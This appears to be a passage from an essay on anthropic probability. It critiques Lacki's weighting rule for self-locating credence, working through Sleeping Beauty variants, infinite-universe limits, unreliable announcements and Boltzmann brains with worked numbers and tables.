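In the published version of WFG, all theories use the same set of weights. This gives an odd result in SB-B′, where the researchers report a sham coin toss each day. After you hear "Heads", your credence in Short is 1/2, as it should be, but your credence is 1/3 in Long with Strategy A (Heads on Monday) and 1/6 in Long with Strategy B (Heads on Tuesday).

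In a Long run you hear "Heads" on exactly one day under either strategy, so nothing seems to favour Strategy A. The imbalance comes from Short, which contains only Monday and so adds to Monday's weight. If the researchers then tell you that the run is Long, Short's entries drop out and your credence in Strategy A becomes 1/2, even though your earlier credence in it conditional on Long was 2/3. Ordinary conditionalization therefore fails on a purely physical fact. Lacki notes in mitigation that "Tails" would have reversed the imbalance, so the reports don't all favour the same strategy.

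He considers fixing this by starting with equal weights on every location, then multiplying each weight by the share of its column that the data don't rule out. But the weights would still depend on theories you had already rejected. In SB-B, learning that the run is Long removes half of Monday's column and none of Tuesday's, so you would think Tuesday twice as likely as Monday.

The preprint's separate weights for each theory make the two strategies equal in SB-B′. If you went further and gave each microhypothesis its own weights, all the weight would go to whichever locations best fit your data, as in the naive rule, and hearing "Heads" would again raise your credence in a Long run to 2/3. Lacki also points out that you then couldn't reject the theory that life on planets like Proxima b has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, if life there is independent of our existence. In an infinite universe,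 some copy of the Earth would still have an inhabited neighbour, and you could suppose that you lived on that copy.

### A test with a hundred locations

A simple test, which isn't in either of Lacki's papers, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose two equally credible theories both predict 100 observers at the same 100 locations. Theory 1 predicts that all of them see a certain datum, while theory 2 predicts that only the observer at location 17 sees it. You see the datum but don't know your location.

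With shared weights, the calculation is as follows:

1. Every entry starts at 1/2. After the datum, theory 1 keeps all its entries, and theory 2 keeps only the one at location 17.
2. The column for location 17 adds up to 1, and each of the other 99 adds up to 1/2. The whole table adds up to 50.5.
3. Location 17 therefore has a weight of 1/50.5, or 2/101.
4. Theory 1's average is 1/2. Theory 2's is 2/101 × 1/2 = 1/101.
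5. Your credence in theory 2 is (1/101) ÷ (1/2 + 1/101) = 2/103, or about 2 per cent.

If each theory has its own weights, all of theory 2's weight moves to location 17. Theory 2's weighted average is then 1/2, the same as theory 1's, so your credence in theory 2 stays at 50 per cent.

Now suppose theory 2 says that exactly one observer sees the datum but doesn't specify which. It then has 100 microhypotheses, each with a prior credence of 1/200. The next table compares the versions.

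| Who shares a set of weights | Credence in a Long run in SB-B′ after "Heads" | Credence in theory 2 if it names the location | Credence in theory 2 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| All theories | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| All microhypotheses of one theory | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Nobody: each microhypothesis has its own | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The middle row shows why it matters what counts as a theory. You could describe the same 100 microhypotheses as one theory with an unknown detail or as 100 separate theories, each with a prior of 1/200. The datum reduces their total credence from 50 per cent to 1 per cent on the first description but leaves it unchanged on the second. Giving each separate theory a tiny prior because it is specific doesn't remove this difference, since the priors already add up to only 1/2.

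This makes separate weights very hard to accept in cosmology. The datum could be a reading of 2.7 K for the background radiation, and theory 2 could be a 3.1 K cosmology that specifies where the one misleading reading occurs. The 2.7 K reading would then not count against theory 2, however many observers the theory predicted would get a different reading. This is Bostrom's original problem about testing theories of a large universe, and it returns for any theory detailed enough to specify where the exceptions are.

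Shared weights solve the problem in this example, but they make your answer depend on how you label the locations, as happens in SB-B when you learn that this is the last day. Separate weights avoid that dependence, but neither version has both of the properties Lacki wants.

### When are two locations the same?

The hundred-location test also assumed that both theories have observers at the same 100 locations. Suppose instead that theory 2's observers are all at locations where theory 1 has none. After you see the datum, the 99 locations where theory 2 predicts something else have no weight, because neither theory puts an observer with your datum there. Theory 2's only location with any weight is the one that fits your datum. Its average is 1/2, and your credence in theory 2 stays at 50 per cent even with shared weights.

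Removing this feature would also remove Lacki's answer to the Doomsday Argument. In SB-B, Tuesday loses all its weight because Short has nobody on that day, so learning that it is Monday doesn't count against Long. Under WFG, then, whether learning your location can count against a theory depends on which of the theory's locations also exist in its rivals.

In Sleeping Beauty it's easy to match locations, because a Monday in one theory corresponds to a Monday in the other. Rival cosmologies may differ in shape, history and number of galaxies, and there may be no natural way to match a place in one to a place in the other. WFG is supposed to apply when you don't know which place is yours, so you can't rely on numbering places outwards from your own.

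Lacki's use of trajectories makes the matching harder, because you have to decide where each one begins and which earlier events belong to it. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, this decision determines whether waking up favours a Long run. Lacki also lets a trajectory begin before the current person's birth, so that later generations can build on their ancestors' observations. That suits science, which is a shared effort, but it means a trajectory isn't simply one person's life. He gives no general definition that would settle such cases.

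### Infinitely many locations

Lacki's formula works only for a finite number of locations, because each weight is a column's share of the table's total. If infinitely many columns each add up to 1/2, the total is infinite and the shares are undefined.

You could try calculating the answer for a finite region and then letting the region grow. Suppose your datum occurs at every location in theory 1 and at a fraction *f* of the locations in theory 2. If both theories have the same locations and equal priors, the published formula gives theory 2 a credence of 2*f* ÷ (1 + 3*f*). This works if *f* converges as the region grows. In Bostrom's example of red and blue periods that keep doubling in length, the fraction of red days oscillates between about 1/3 and 2/3. If theory 2 has that pattern and theory 1 is red throughout, your credence in theory 2 after seeing red oscillates between 1/3 and 4/9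 and has no limit.

Lacki suggests two other approaches, one of which is to replace the weights with a probability density, as statisticians do for quantities that can take any value in a range. That still requires choosing a density, and cosmologists haven't agreed on how to assign probabilities in an infinite universe.

His other suggestion uses the idea that a Hubble volume, a region about the size of the observable universe, can have only a finite number of configurations. All the volumes that are identical at the start of an experiment could count as one location, which would make the table finite. But merging them loses information about how common each configuration is. Unless you put that information back, a very rare configuration would get the same starting entry as a very common one.

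### An announcement that may be wrong

In SB-B, a reliable announcement that it is Monday leaves your credence in a Long run at 1/2. In the preprint, Lacki finds that this credence falls to 1/3 if the announcement is unreliable and the stated day is right only half the time. It seems strange that an unreliable announcement should change your credence more than a reliable one.

The calculation gives this result if the researchers always say "Monday" in a Short run, but are equally likely to name either day each time they wake you in a Long run. Hearing "Monday" then leaves Short's entry at 1/2 and reduces both of Long's entries to 1/4. Long's average is 1/4 whatever the weights are, so your credence in Long is (1/4) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 1/3.

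On that reading, the answer is defensible. Even if you already knew that it was Monday, what the researchers said would be evidence about the length of the run, because they could have said "Tuesday" in a Long run but not in a Short one. It is therefore ordinary physical evidence, like the number on a ball drawn from an urn. If they were just as likely to name the wrong day in a Short run, hearing "Monday" would halve Short's entry too, and your credence would stay at 1/2.

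The example shows that Lacki's protection against the Doomsday Argument depends on how you learn your location. If the announcement is right 90 per cent of the time in a Long run and is always "Monday" in a Short run, the published formula reduces your credence in Long to 0.46. You can't treat a report as purely indexical until you know that errors in it are equally likely at your location under each theory.

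### Boltzmann brains

Boltzmann brains, which form by chance fluctuation, are the hardest practical test for any of these rules. Nearly all such brains with your exact memories would see their surroundings dissolve almost at once, so one might hope that a stable world is evidence that you evolved.

Lacki compares a false cosmology with a true one. The false cosmology contains only N_b Boltzmann brains with your memories. The true one contains the same N_b brains and also N_e evolved observers. An evolved observer is certain to see a stable world, whereas a Boltzmann brain sees one with a small probability η. If the cosmologies start with equal credence and you see a stable world, your credence in the true one becomes

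P(true) = (N_e + 2η²N_b) ÷ [N_e(1 + η) + 4η²N_b]

Suppose there is one evolved observer and a million Boltzmann brains, and η is 1/10,000. The numerator is 1 + 0.02 = 1.02, and the denominator is 1.0001 + 0.04 = 1.0401. Your credence in the true cosmology rises from 1/2 to 0.98.

The formula works as intended when η is small and N_e is much larger than 2η²N_b. It fails when Boltzmann brains are so numerous that 2η²N_b is much larger than N_e, because the credence then returns to 1/2. The preprint's formula has the same limit. Keeping one evolved observer and η = 1/10,000, the results are:

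| Boltzmann brains | Credence in the true cosmology: WFG | Credence in the true cosmology: SSA | Credence that you evolved, if the true cosmology is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 million | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| 10 billion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.000001 |

The SSA column uses all observers with your memories as the reference class. Lacki regards WFG's stronger shift as an advantage, but the second row makes this doubtful. You would be 98 per cent confident in the cosmology with an evolved observer, while thinking you had only a 1 per cent chance of being that observer if that cosmology were correct. About 101 observers see a stable world in that cosmology and about 100 in the other, so the observation hardly seems to distinguish between them.

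The shift is so large because η reduces both the Boltzmann brains' entries and the weights of their locations, which is why the formula contains η². The evolved observer's entry is 10,000 times larger than any Boltzmann brain's, so it dominates the average even with very little weight.

If you had seen the world dissolve instead, the evolved observer's location would have lost all its weight, because that observer couldn't have seen this, and the two cosmologies would have stayed at 1/2 each. Seeing a stable world therefore raises your credence in the true cosmology, but seeing a dissolving one doesn't lower it. The same one-way shift occurs in SB-D. Lacki wanted to eliminate this fault, but some of WFG's apparent success with Boltzmann brains comes from it.

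In the physical theories that cause the problem, η is far smaller than 1/10,000. Lacki puts it at much less than 1 in e^(10²⁵). The formula could therefore still work with an enormous number of Boltzmann brains, but in a universe that produces them forever, their number would eventually exceed any limit.

Even if the ratio is favourable, the calculation relies on memory. It assumes that you had your starting credences a moment ago and have since watched the world remain stable. A Boltzmann brain could form with false memories of this, and such brains may outnumber evolved observers. Lacki concludes that you might have to reset your credences about cosmology at every moment, in which case you could never accumulate evidence that the world is stable.
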